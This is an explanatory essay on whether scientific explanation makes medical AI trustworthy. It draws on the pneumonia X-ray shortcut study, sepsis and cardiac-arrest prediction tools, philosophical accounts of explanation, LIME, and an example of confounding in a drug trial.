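# Scientific explanation and the trustworthiness of AI systems

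## What does it mean for an explanation to make an AI system trustworthy?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for explaining artificial intelligence systems and their outputs. The field exists because many of the most accurate systems are black boxes, meaning that people can see their inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the systems get from one to the other. Researchers call this opacity. Much of the argument over opacity concerns medicine, where software now reads scans and screens emergency calls, and where doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody knows. In *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, Boge and Mosig (2024) ask whether scientific explanation can improve the trustworthiness of AI systems. Boge, a philosopher, and Mosig, a bioinformatician, answer yes, provided that experiments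 can test the explanation. Whether they are right depends first on what "trustworthy" means and what an explanation is supposed to contribute, and then on what makes an explanation scientific.

### How a classifier learns

Most of the systems in dispute are classifiers. A classifier is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", usually by computing a probability. Developers train it on thousands of labelled images instead of writing its rules themselves. They run the images through the function, measure how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the function) to reduce the error. They repeat this many times, stop when results on a held-back set of images no longer improve, and then report the accuracy on another set that played no part in training.

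A deep neural network is a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic, each feeding the next. Anyone who has a copy can read every parameter and retrace every multiplication. But there are millions of parameters, and no single one stands for anything a doctor would recognise, such as a shadow in the left lung. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, adopts the sociologist Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity due to corporate or state secrecy, lack of technical training, and the complexity of machine learning itself. XAI is a response to the complexity, which would remain even if every company published its code and every doctor learned to program.

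Developers can avoid the problem by building an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to follow its calculation. Examples include a short decision tree or a formula that adds up a few weighted risk factors. Alternatively, they can keep the network and apply a separate method after training to produce a post hoc explanation. For medical images, this is usually a heatmap, which colours each part of the image according to its estimated relevance to the output. Researchers disagree about whether such methods correctly show what the network does.

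### The pneumonia X-rays

Good test results can hide many problems. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a standard type of neural network, with 6,963,081 parameters, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. The share of images with signs of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

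They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen pneumonia image a higher score than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. After training on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai, the network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

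The network's pooled score of 0.931 is higher than its score on either hospital's images alone, which was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. This can happen because the pooled test also compares images across hospitals. About nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about four in five of the others came from NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image does well, even though it uses nothing in the images themselves. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule, and it scored 0.861.

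A network can use this only if X-rays reveal which hospital system they came from, and they do. The team trained a second network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Heatmaps for that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient, visible in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have hidden the origin, because other parts of the image also reveal it. When the team divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty.

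These heatmaps come from the network that identifies the hospital, so they show that the signal was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, the team assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varying only how the cases were split between the two. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. The network's output depended more on the hospital when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia.

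The study has limitations. Indiana contributed only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Part of Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate may come from loose labelling, since the program that read its radiology reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist only raised the possibility. The network trained on both hospitals still had the highest score in Indiana (networks trained on one hospital reached 0.725 and 0.756), so it had presumably learned something about pneumonia, but it would have been a mistake to expect a score of 0.931 elsewhere.

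The problem also occurs within a single hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department without error, and the pneumonia rate was higher in the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Boge and Mosig, who use the case to motivate XAI, say the emergency department had the higher rate, which contradicts the original data.

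### Trust and trustworthiness

A doctor who had read only the figure of 0.931 might well have trusted the pneumonia network, whether or not it deserved that trust. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude a person holds towards a system, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. In its examples, a judge puts great trust in a racist program for assessing defendants, and an elderly person distrusts a navigation system despite knowing that it works very reliably.

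The first version of a sepsis warning model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, was among the most widely deployed tools for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* recounts that independent evaluations found it performed poorly. Its AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model was a regression formula with fixed weights, a type normally considered inherently interpretable, but this simple form did not guarantee quality. Hundreds of US hospitals now use the second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that this version had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health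 systems, with many false alerts, and notes that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

The closest example of the opposite case is a randomised trial in Copenhagen, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021). It tested a model that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. Across 169,049 calls, the model identified 85.0% of the arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. The trial then compared calls in which the dispatcher saw the alert with calls in which the software suppressed it, counting only arrests that the model had identified. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Ignoring the alerts may have been reasonable, because only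 17.8% of them were correct. Hildt thinks the lack of any explanation could have contributed, but no study has investigated the dispatchers' reasons.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls trust in a system warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, the paper proposes measuring how much people trust the system, making the system worse or better, and measuring their trust again. If their trust does not change, something else was causing it, perhaps an attractive screen design.

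Trustworthiness covers more than accuracy. *Update Opacity* (2026) cites an international standard that defines it as the ability "to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", which includes privacy and accountability as well as reliability. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, because trust presupposes an agent with goodwill or obligations. A burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, but it would be odd to say that the burglar trusts her. This is a fair point about what patients want from doctors. But the debate about explanation mostly needs only a weaker sense of trust, a willingness to rely on a system, and Hatherley accepts that AI systems can be reliable.

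### Three claims about explanation

"Explanation makes AI trustworthy" can mean that explanations lead people to trust a system, give evidence that it deserves trust, or help developers improve it. The pneumonia network shows that an explanation can do one of these without doing another.

Suppose a radiologist receives a heatmap with each diagnosis, and the map is bright over the lungs. The radiologist may well become more willing to rely on the network. But most of the image contained clues to the hospital, so a network that identified the hospital from the lung region could produce the same map as one that detected disease there. The map therefore increases trust without improving the network, and it provides little evidence that the network detects disease.

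The network from the balanced training set did about equally well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and in Indiana. If someone could show that its scores follow the cloudy patches that pneumonia causes in the lung, this would be evidence that the network deserves trust, though it would give the developers nothing to repair and might not change how much anyone trusts the network. Kästner and colleagues point out that an explanation cannot raise trust that is already complete, may leave trust unchanged if the person cannot understand it, and may even lower trust if it exposes a fault.

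Evidence of this sort bears on how much a system needs to be monitored in use. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) connects the justification for thinking a system trustworthy with the need to monitor it, since trusting something means not constantly checking it. Explanation is not the only source of such justification. Jacovi and colleagues compare explanation to a doctor who cites respectable studies, and contrast this with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. The Indiana test is closer to the track record, because it revealed a drop in the network's performance without explaining the network's inner workings.

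Kästner and colleagues go further and make justification part of the definition. They call a system trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer detector can therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist with no insight into it. A good explanation would make the detector more trustworthy to the oncologist without changing its parameters. Someone who uses "trustworthy" only for properties of the system itself would say that the explanation only revealed trustworthiness the detector already had. The difference is partly verbal, but it changes what one has to prove. An explanation that supplies missing justification improves trustworthiness almost by definition in Kästner and colleagues' sense, while the stricter usage requires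 the system itself to improve.

Developers can use an explanation to improve an AI system even if nobody else sees it. For example, a heatmap that highlights a metal token in an X-ray gives them a reason to retrain the network. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a repair for another misleading clue, the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the patient. Training a pneumonia classifier so that its output did not depend on this direction improved its results at outside hospitals. Developers need to know about a clue before they can make this kind of repair, but a heatmap is only one way to find it. Zech and colleagues noticed differences between the ward and emergency scanners by looking through the images. Doctors who never see the explanation gain no new reason to trust the repaired network. Even those who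 see it learn about a fault in the old network, and the new one still has to be tested.

### A divided literature

Writers on medical AI disagree about whether it needs to be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications that argued for or against the necessity of explainability, and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. The philosopher Alex John London leads the opponents and puts accuracy first. Luciano Floridi, also a philosopher, leads the supporters and wants explicability to become a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Research on AI ethics more widely is similarly divided. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two AI ethics conferences, finds a tension between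 basing trustworthiness on interpretability and basing it on demonstrated reliability, even if the system is opaque.

Blackman and Veerapen sort the medical arguments into nine themes, including informed consent, legal liability and scientific discovery. Under the theme of trust, the two sides sometimes discuss different claims. One writer they quote asks how patients can trust their lives to decisions whose pathways are unknown. An opponent replies that accuracy and reliability matter most for trustworthiness. Both could be right, if patients want explanations before they will rely on a system but a test record is better evidence that the system is trustworthy.

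They themselves conclude that the arguments so far do not show explainability to be necessary, except where a black box would decide without a human. A tally of publications cannot settle the question, because it measures which view authors favor, not how good their arguments are. Boge and Mosig's question also does not require explainability to be necessary, since an explanation could improve a system's trustworthiness without being indispensable to it.

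## What is a scientific explanation, and can there be one of an AI system?

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, hold that explanations of AI systems should meet the same standards as explanations in the rest of science. Philosophers disagree about what those standards are, and scientists have not always seen explanation as one of their aims. According to Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, the physicists Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem judged theories by how accurately they describe phenomena, not by whether they explain them. The modern debate began in 1948 with an account by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who called the thing to be explained the explanandum and the statements that explain it the explanans.

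The main accounts of scientific explanation are easiest to compare on a single question. Suppose a pathologist scans a slide of stained tissue and a neural network labels it cancerous. Why did the network give it that label?

### Laws and probabilities

Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological account (from the Greek *nomos*, law) treats an explanation as an argument. The premises, called the explanans, must all be true and include at least one general law and some particular facts. The conclusion, called the explanandum, must follow from them by deduction. In an example from *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), a steel ball moves across a table because magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet near.

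For the slide, the particular facts are its pixel values. The network's own rules have to serve as the laws: its parameters, the order of its calculations, and the rule that it returns the most probable label. The label then follows from these facts and rules by arithmetic. Early medical programs fit the account better. MYCIN, which helped doctors choose drugs for infections, applied explicit rules, and a doctor could ask it for the reasoning behind its advice.

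The best-known objection to the account concerns a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a pole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long. We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. Both deductions meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions. Medical formulas can be reversed in the same way. If a risk score is a patient's age plus two points for each previous heart attack, then a score of 74 and two heart attacks imply that the patient is 70, but the score does not explain the patient's age.

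A deduction can also include irrelevant facts. The philosopher Henry Kyburg imagined someone who casts a spell on table salt and explains that it dissolved in water because all hexed salt dissolves. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the spell did nothing. A deduction of the slide's label has a similar fault if it lists the pixels in the blank margin of the glass alongside those of the tumour without indicating which mattered.

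On Wesley Salmon's statistical relevance account, a factor C helps to explain why a member of class A has property B only if it changes the probability of B, that is, if P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A). Hexed salt dissolves exactly as often as other salt, so the spell doesn't help to explain why it dissolves. Suppose the network labels 30% of all slides cancerous, but 90% of those with large, irregular cell nuclei. The nuclei are then relevant to the label, and a full explanation would divide the slides by every relevant factor and give the probability of the label for each group.

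Statistical relevance is still only correlation. In Zech and colleagues' pneumonia X-rays, the hospital was statistically relevant to the disease, but moving an X-ray to another hospital's archive would not have changed whether the patient had pneumonia. Similarly, the brand of scanner could be relevant to the slide's label only because the cancer clinic happens to own that brand.

### Causes and mechanisms

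Salmon later concluded that explanations have to cite causes. On his causal-mechanical account, published in 1984, an explanation traces the physical processes that led to an event and the points at which they met. For example, noise-cancelling headphones work because two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, meet and cancel out. An explanation of this kind for the slide's label would trace electrical currents through a computer chip, and it could be true but of no use to a pathologist.

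James Woodward's interventionist account, which models causation on experiments, comes closer to what the pathologist wants. On this account, X is a cause of Y if changing X, and nothing else that affects Y, would change Y. This gives the right answer about the flagpole, because a taller pole would lengthen the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by tilting the ground wouldn't change the pole. To explain the label, someone could replace the irregular nuclei in the image with normal ones, leave every other pixel alone, and run the network again.

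DeGrave and colleagues did this kind of experiment on networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays, as Oh and Jin (2026) recount in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the marker that distinguishes the patient's left side from the right. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The marker was therefore a cause of the output, although it has nothing to do with Covid-19.

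The new mechanists, a group of philosophers who took biology as their model, hold that an explanation must do more than list causes. It must identify the parts of a system and what each part does, from start to finish without gaps. In protein synthesis, for example, messenger RNA binds to a ribosome, which moves along it and assembles the protein. A mechanistic explanation of the slide's label would identify which parts of the network respond to the outlines of nuclei, which parts combine those responses, and how the result reaches the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to provide explanations of this type.

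### Unification and context

Some of the most admired explanations in science show that apparently different things follow from the same principles, as Newton's laws do for planets, tides and cannonballs. Prasetya's *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* describes the unificationist account that Philip Kitcher built on this observation. Kitcher treats explanations as arguments that fit general patterns, such as "insert the masses and positions, then derive the motion". On his account, a set of patterns explains better the more phenomena it covers, the fewer patterns it needs, and the more strictly each pattern limits what may be inserted.

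Prasetya argues that neural networks fail this test. A network that classifies one kind of medical image covers few phenomena, and deriving its output requires a separate premise for every weight. The pattern is strict, because it accepts only pixel values as inputs, but it unifies very little. On this account, the calculation that produced the slide's label does not explain the label.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation which unifies less is a worse explanation, but still an explanation. This weakens Kitcher's account more than they acknowledge. Kitcher excludes the derivation of the flagpole's height from its shadow because it does not belong to the set of arguments that best unifies our beliefs. If derivations from less unifying sets also count as explanations, so does this one. They argue more convincingly that unification is a property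 of whole theories, and that the theory of machine learning does have general patterns, since the same training method and network design serve for many tasks. But those patterns explain how networks learn in general, not why this network gave this slide this label.

On pragmatic accounts, a good explanation also depends on who is asking. Bas van Fraassen argues that a why-question always asks why one thing happened rather than another, and that the context supplies the alternative. "Why did the network call this slide cancerous?" may mean "rather than benign", "rather than uncertain", or "when it cleared the neighbouring slide from the same patient". A good answer to the first question may not answer the third. An engineer who suspects a faulty scanner also needs different facts from a surgeon who must decide whether to operate. However, an explanation can fit the context and satisfy the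 surgeon but still be false.

### The requirement of testable predictions

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argued in 2009 that theories of explanation had neglected prediction. In her view, an explanation is a tool for making new predictions, and it is scientific only if it leads to predictions that people can test. For example, explaining an earthquake by the movement of two plates implies that earthquakes should cluster along the boundary between them, which seismologists can check. They could test no such prediction if the earthquake were explained as a punishment for sin. The requirement is compatible with the other accounts, because laws, causes and mechanisms can all yield predictions.

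The full list of the network's parameters predicts the label of every other slide, but only by repeating the network's own calculation, so it adds no new claim that an experiment could refute. The statement "the network called the slide cancerous because of the irregular nuclei in the upper left" does make such a claim. If it is true, painting normal nuclei over the irregular ones should change the label. A heatmap that is bright in the upper left implies less, because the region could matter for its nuclei, its colour or its blurred focus. Someone has to state which of these it was before the heatmap can be tested.

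Both predictions so far concern the network. A pathologist might also make a prediction about the tissue, such as that the bright region contains a particular protein, and a laboratory could check it with another stain. Boge and Mosig want explanations of this kind, which experiments on the sample itself can refute.

### Do the traditional accounts fit neural networks?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks have always been explainable. Their example is a network that rates breast density, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images and tested it on 8,977. In the test, it agreed with expert radiologists 77% of the time on a four-step scale and 87% of the time on whether the tissue was dense. A single rating can be explained deductively by deriving it from the pixel values and all the weights, and the network's accuracy can be explained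 statistically by inferring it from facts about its training. Causal and mechanistic explanations describe how signals pass from node to node and layer to layer.

They argue that complexity doesn't prevent explanation. If a conclusion follows from a law, it also follows from a hundred smaller laws that together imply that law, and a deduction with millions of premises is still a deduction. They call this the indefeasibility of explanation. Complexity can still prevent understanding, which depends on the person as well as the explanation. The remedy is what they call interpretation, which means replacing an explanation with one that people find easier to understand. They illustrate it with a network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number, h(x) = |x|. Someone who only enters positive numbers can use the simpler rule f(x) = x without ever getting a wrong answer.

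Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that the claim is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means the causes of the output, since every output has causes, and false if it means that someone can always truly describe those causes. Erasmus and colleagues reject the first meaning, so the dispute is about the second, and Páez's arguments about it vary in strength.

One of them is that nobody can verify which parameters a network uses in its hidden layers. Páez points out that many different settings of the parameters fit the training data about equally well, so nobody can tell from the data which setting produced an output. This is true, but anyone with a copy of the network can read the setting directly. The argument therefore applies only to those without a copy, such as a hospital that buys access to a system whose maker keeps the parameters secret.

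Páez also argues that no deterministic law connects inputs with outputs, since no class of inputs always produces the correct decision. But the fact to be explained is that the network gave a particular label, correct or not, and a trained classifier normally gives the same label whenever it receives the same image. Páez relies on this later in the chapter, objecting to the statistical explanation because a trained network does not behave randomly.

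The argument about laws is better. Hempel required laws to be general, so a summary of particular facts did not count as one. "Magnetic fields attract ferrous metals" is true of all ferrous metals, while a list of weights describes one artefact built for one task. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the list is more than a summary of past cases, because the weights determine an output for every possible image, not only for those in the training set. But the list still describes a single object, like the blueprint of a particular clock. They could also count the weights among the particular facts, but then the only general statements left are those of arithmetic, and the result is a mathematical proof rather than an explanation by laws of nature.

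Páez is also right about the statistical explanation. Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain why the network is usually accurate, not why it rated a particular mammogram as it did. If someone asks why the network labeled a mammogram cancerous, telling them that the network is reliable and that the mammogram probably shows cancer doesn't explain how the network reached that label.

Páez objects to causal explanations of neural networks because the signals in a network are numbers, which do not physically act on one another as particles do. Páez locates the real causes in the hardware, where they can differ each time the program runs. This objection applies to Salmon's account of causal explanation, which requires physical processes, but not to Woodward's, which requires only that changing one thing changes another. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, changed the output by moving a marker.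 Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues did not use Woodward's account. They set it aside because it requires explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying", and they wanted to keep such standards out of the definition.

Páez has a separate objection to methods that explain an output by stating what would have changed it, for example "with a higher income, you would have received the loan". These methods usually vary one input and hold the others fixed, but a person whose income rises may also pay off debts. The objection is serious if the applicant wants to know what to do next, but weaker if the question is why the program refused, because anyone testing the program can change one input without changing the rest.

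Páez concludes that the field should give up the word "explanation" and aim for "understandable AI". For Páez, understanding a system means being able to use what one knows about it, for instance to work out how the output would change if the input did. Researchers can measure this by asking people to predict the system's output in new cases. Erasmus and colleagues also think that people lack understanding, so the disagreement over the word matters less than it seems, and less than the disagreement over truth. Páez accepts a simplified model as a source of understanding if it is "true enough", which raises the question of how far an explanation may depart from the system it explains.

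### Simplified explanations

The method LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) shows what such a departure looks like. To explain the slide's label, it divides the image into patches, makes many copies with different patches greyed out, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies that most resemble the original:

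score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here each z is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and each weight w measures how much that patch adds to the score. The pathologist sees the patches with the largest weights.

Critics call the result a rationalisation. The network does not compute this formula and sometimes gives a different answer, so people who rely on the formula may only think they understand the network. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both facts but denies that they rule out real understanding, because respected scientific models share both features. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never attracted one another. No such gas exists and the law's predictions are only approximate, but students who learn it still come to understand something about gases.

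A more extreme example is the model biologists use to explain why vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to hungry neighbours. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove complications that would hide the relevant pattern, which is that a bat that shares does better in the long run because others later share with it.

Fleisher finds three benefits of such idealisations in LIME. The formula is simple enough for a person to work out with pen and paper. LIME also shows which factors make no difference by setting their weights to zero, as the gas law does with the attraction between molecules. Finally, it focuses on one pattern by leaving out others that are real but not of interest, as the bat model leaves out sexual reproduction.

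The last two benefits are hard to reconcile. A patch may be greyed out because it makes no difference, or because the formula omits it even though it does. Physicists can tell these cases apart for the gas law because they have van der Waals's more accurate equation and know at which pressures and temperatures the simple law fails. A pathologist looking at a LIME picture usually has no more accurate formula and doesn't know where the simple one fails. The analogy therefore shows that a false model can give understanding, but each particular explanation still has to be justified, as the gas law has been.

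Fleisher concedes much of this. LIME and a similar method, SHAP, may select different features as the most important for the same output, and some methods are easy to manipulate. Fleisher replies that XAI models should face the same tests as other scientific models, above all whether their predictions hold. In one respect they should be easier to test, because anyone with access to the network can cover a patch and see whether the score falls as the formula predicts, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of bats. The rationalisation objection therefore does not show that post hoc explanations can never work, though it is still reasonable to suspect untested explanations of being rationalisations.

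### Explaining the model and explaining the world

So far, the thing to be explained has been the network's label. But the pathologist may really want to know why the tissue is cancerous, and the two questions are easy to confuse. In *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, the philosopher Juan Durán proposes a structure that exposes this confusion. Under it, anyone who offers a scientific explanation of an AI system should state what does the explaining, what it explains, and how the two are related. Durán leaves open which account of explanation defines that relation. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* similarly advises neuroscientists who use networks to predict brain activity to specify what about the brain the network explains and which aspect of the network explains it.

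Durán also objects that researchers have long treated classifications as explanations. Suppose a short decision tree imitates the network with the rule "if the nuclei are large and crowded, then cancerous". The rule sorts slides but doesn't explain why the network responds to such nuclei or why tumours have them. Durán's demand for more than classification is stricter than necessary if the only question is which features the label depends on, since on an interventionist account a rule that correctly predicts the effect of changing the nuclei already explains something. But the demand does prevent people from presenting the rule as an explanation of cancer.

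The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that what we can understand about the world from an opaque model is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's opacity. Sullivan's main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move when too few of their neighbours are like them, and divided neighbourhoods result even if nobody wants them. Whether this model helps to explain real segregation depends on whether real households behave this way, not on how a programmer implements it.

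The comparison with Schelling's model is limited, because people can ignore that model's code only if they already know its rule, which fits into one sentence. Nobody can state the rule by which a deep neural network recognises a tumour. More evidence that the network's labels are correct would strengthen its link to the phenomenon but would not supply the rule.

Boge and Mosig make the point with AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's neural network for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Scientists had worked on this task for half a century, and the success contributed to a Nobel Prize. The evidence linking the model to real proteins is very strong, because the model learned from roughly 170,000 known structures. But in the words of the science writer Philip Ball, the algorithm "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it". It finds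 correlations between sequences and structures and does not give the mechanism by which a chain of amino acids folds.

In a reply to Sullivan that Boge and Mosig take up, the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart distinguish two kinds of understanding. Objectual understanding concerns a subject as a whole, and biologists have gained a great deal of it from AlphaFold2, because they can now survey the shapes of proteins that nobody had measured. Explanatory understanding concerns why something happens, and AlphaFold2 alone gives biologists little understanding of why proteins fold as they do. Sullivan's claim that people can understand the world with a model they do not understand is therefore plausible for objectual understanding, but Räz and Beisbart reject it for explanatory understanding.

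They conclude that scientists need to know which features a network uses and how it combines them. Boge and Mosig agree that scientists need to know the features, but think they can often find them without learning how the network works. In their example from particle physics, researchers trained networks to separate interesting collisions from background, then gave them extra quantities derived from the laws of physics. The networks hardly improved, but their performance collapsed when researchers removed the information about such quantities from the data. Together, the results suggest that the networks had extracted this information from the data, though nobody learned where or how they stored it. Zech and colleagues' experiment with balanced pneumonia rates had the same logic. It showed, without anyone examining the network's parameters, that the network was using the hospital as a cue.

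Boge and Mosig distinguish a narrow sense of XAI, which covers methods that explain how an AI system works, from a broad sense, which also covers methods that reveal what the system has learned from the data. What it has learned may point to a process in the world. LIME can serve both purposes, while the particle physicists' removal of information counts as XAI only in the broad sense. Even in the broad sense, Boge and Mosig do not think the output of an XAI method is itself an explanation of the phenomenon. It can help scientists find one if they combine it with background knowledge and test the implications.

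### Two models with the same predictions

Oh and Jin argue that a faithful explanation of a model does not necessarily describe the phenomenon the model reliably predicts, even when both the model and the explanation are perfect. Researchers establish reliability by comparing the model's outputs with what happens in the world, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model works in the way the phenomenon works.

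Suppose a bricklayer lays one brick on the first day, two on the second, three on the third, and so on. One model predicts the total after n days by adding 1 + 2 + 3 + … + n. Another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Both give 55 after ten days, and they agree for any number of days. A faithful explanation of the first model describes a series of additions that match the bricklayer's daily work, while a faithful explanation of the second describes a multiplication and a halving, which match nothing the bricklayer does. Both models are perfectly reliable and both explanations are perfectly faithful, so an observer can't use either quality to tell which explanation also fits the bricklayer.

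Medical data can create the same situation. Suppose sick patients usually lie in a different position from healthy ones during an X-ray. One model predicts disease from signs in the lungs, and another predicts it from the position of the body. As long as position and disease go together in every hospital that researchers can test, the two models make identical predictions and get identical scores. Testing at more hospitals can distinguish the models only if the connection doesn't hold at one of them. This happened with the Covid-19 networks, which lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

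A single patient who is sick but lies in the position typical of healthy patients could show whether the model relies on signs of disease or on position. If no such patient turns up, researchers have to create a test case. They could add signs of disease to an image without changing the patient's position, or find a ward that positions every patient the same way. Either approach requires knowledge of disease and X-rays that neither the model nor its explanation contains.

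Oh and Jin consider the reply that developers could build such knowledge in by allowing only models whose parts correspond to the real causes. A faithful explanation of a model like that would describe the world, but it would do so because the developers put the structure there, and the same doubt applies to any details they left to training. The argument still allows a more modest use of XAI, in which a faithful explanation suggests how a phenomenon might work, if scientists have independent reasons to take the suggestion seriously or a way to test it.

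The argument is sound for mechanisms but less convincing for the other things Oh and Jin count as structure, including what would happen under different conditions. Although the formula n(n + 1)/2 does not describe the bricklayer's routine, it correctly predicts how many more bricks one extra day would bring, which is already explanatory on Woodward's account. A perfectly reliable model could therefore explain a good deal about a phenomenon if its inputs are causes and its output is their effect.

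Diagnostic models mostly infer causes from effects. A tumour causes the appearance of a slide, and the network infers the tumour from that appearance, just as one can infer the height of a flagpole from its shadow. Changing the pixels would change the network's label but would not affect the tumour. Even a completely faithful explanation of the network therefore shows which signs the network uses, not why the patient has cancer.

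This may not matter to a doctor who only wants the right diagnosis, and Oh and Jin accept that a record of correct predictions can justify believing the next one. But if a hospital changed how it positions its patients, the two X-ray models' predictions would diverge. A radiologist couldn't foresee this from the models' scores, but could from explanations showing that one model relies on the lungs and the other on the patient's posture, because a radiologist knows which of the two is evidence of disease.

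## How does medicine weigh knowing that a treatment works against knowing why?

Many treatments worked long before anyone knew why, and some with convincing explanations turned out to be useless or harmful. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) recount in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* how both sides in the debate about medical AI cite this history, London in favour of accuracy and Boge and Mosig in favour of explanation. Judging which side reads it better requires knowing what a clinical trial can prove.

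### How a randomised trial isolates a cause

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same infection, 500 with mild cases and 500 with severe ones. Doctors worry that a new drug is hard to tolerate, so they give it to 400 of the mild patients but only 100 of the severe ones. The drug does nothing, so 80% of mild patients and 40% of severe patients recover with or without it.

| | Mild cases recovered | Severe cases recovered | All recovered |
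|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 320 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 360 of 500 (72%) |
| Did not take it | 80 of 100 | 160 of 400 | 240 of 500 (48%) |

The drug looks excellent because the patients who took it were less ill to begin with. Severity is a confounder, meaning it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

Statisticians write the 72% as p(B | A), the probability of recovery (B) among people who happened to take the drug (A). A doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs a different number, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as p(B | do(A)). This is the probability of recovery if someone gave the drug to the whole population, mild and severe cases alike. For the example:

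p(B | A) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.72

p(B | do(A)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60

Both lines use the same recovery rates, 0.8 for mild cases and 0.4 for severe ones. The upper line weights them by the mix of patients who took the drug, 80% mild and 20% severe, and the lower line weights them by the mix in the whole population. If nobody took the drug, the recovery rate would also be 0.60, so the drug's effect is zero.

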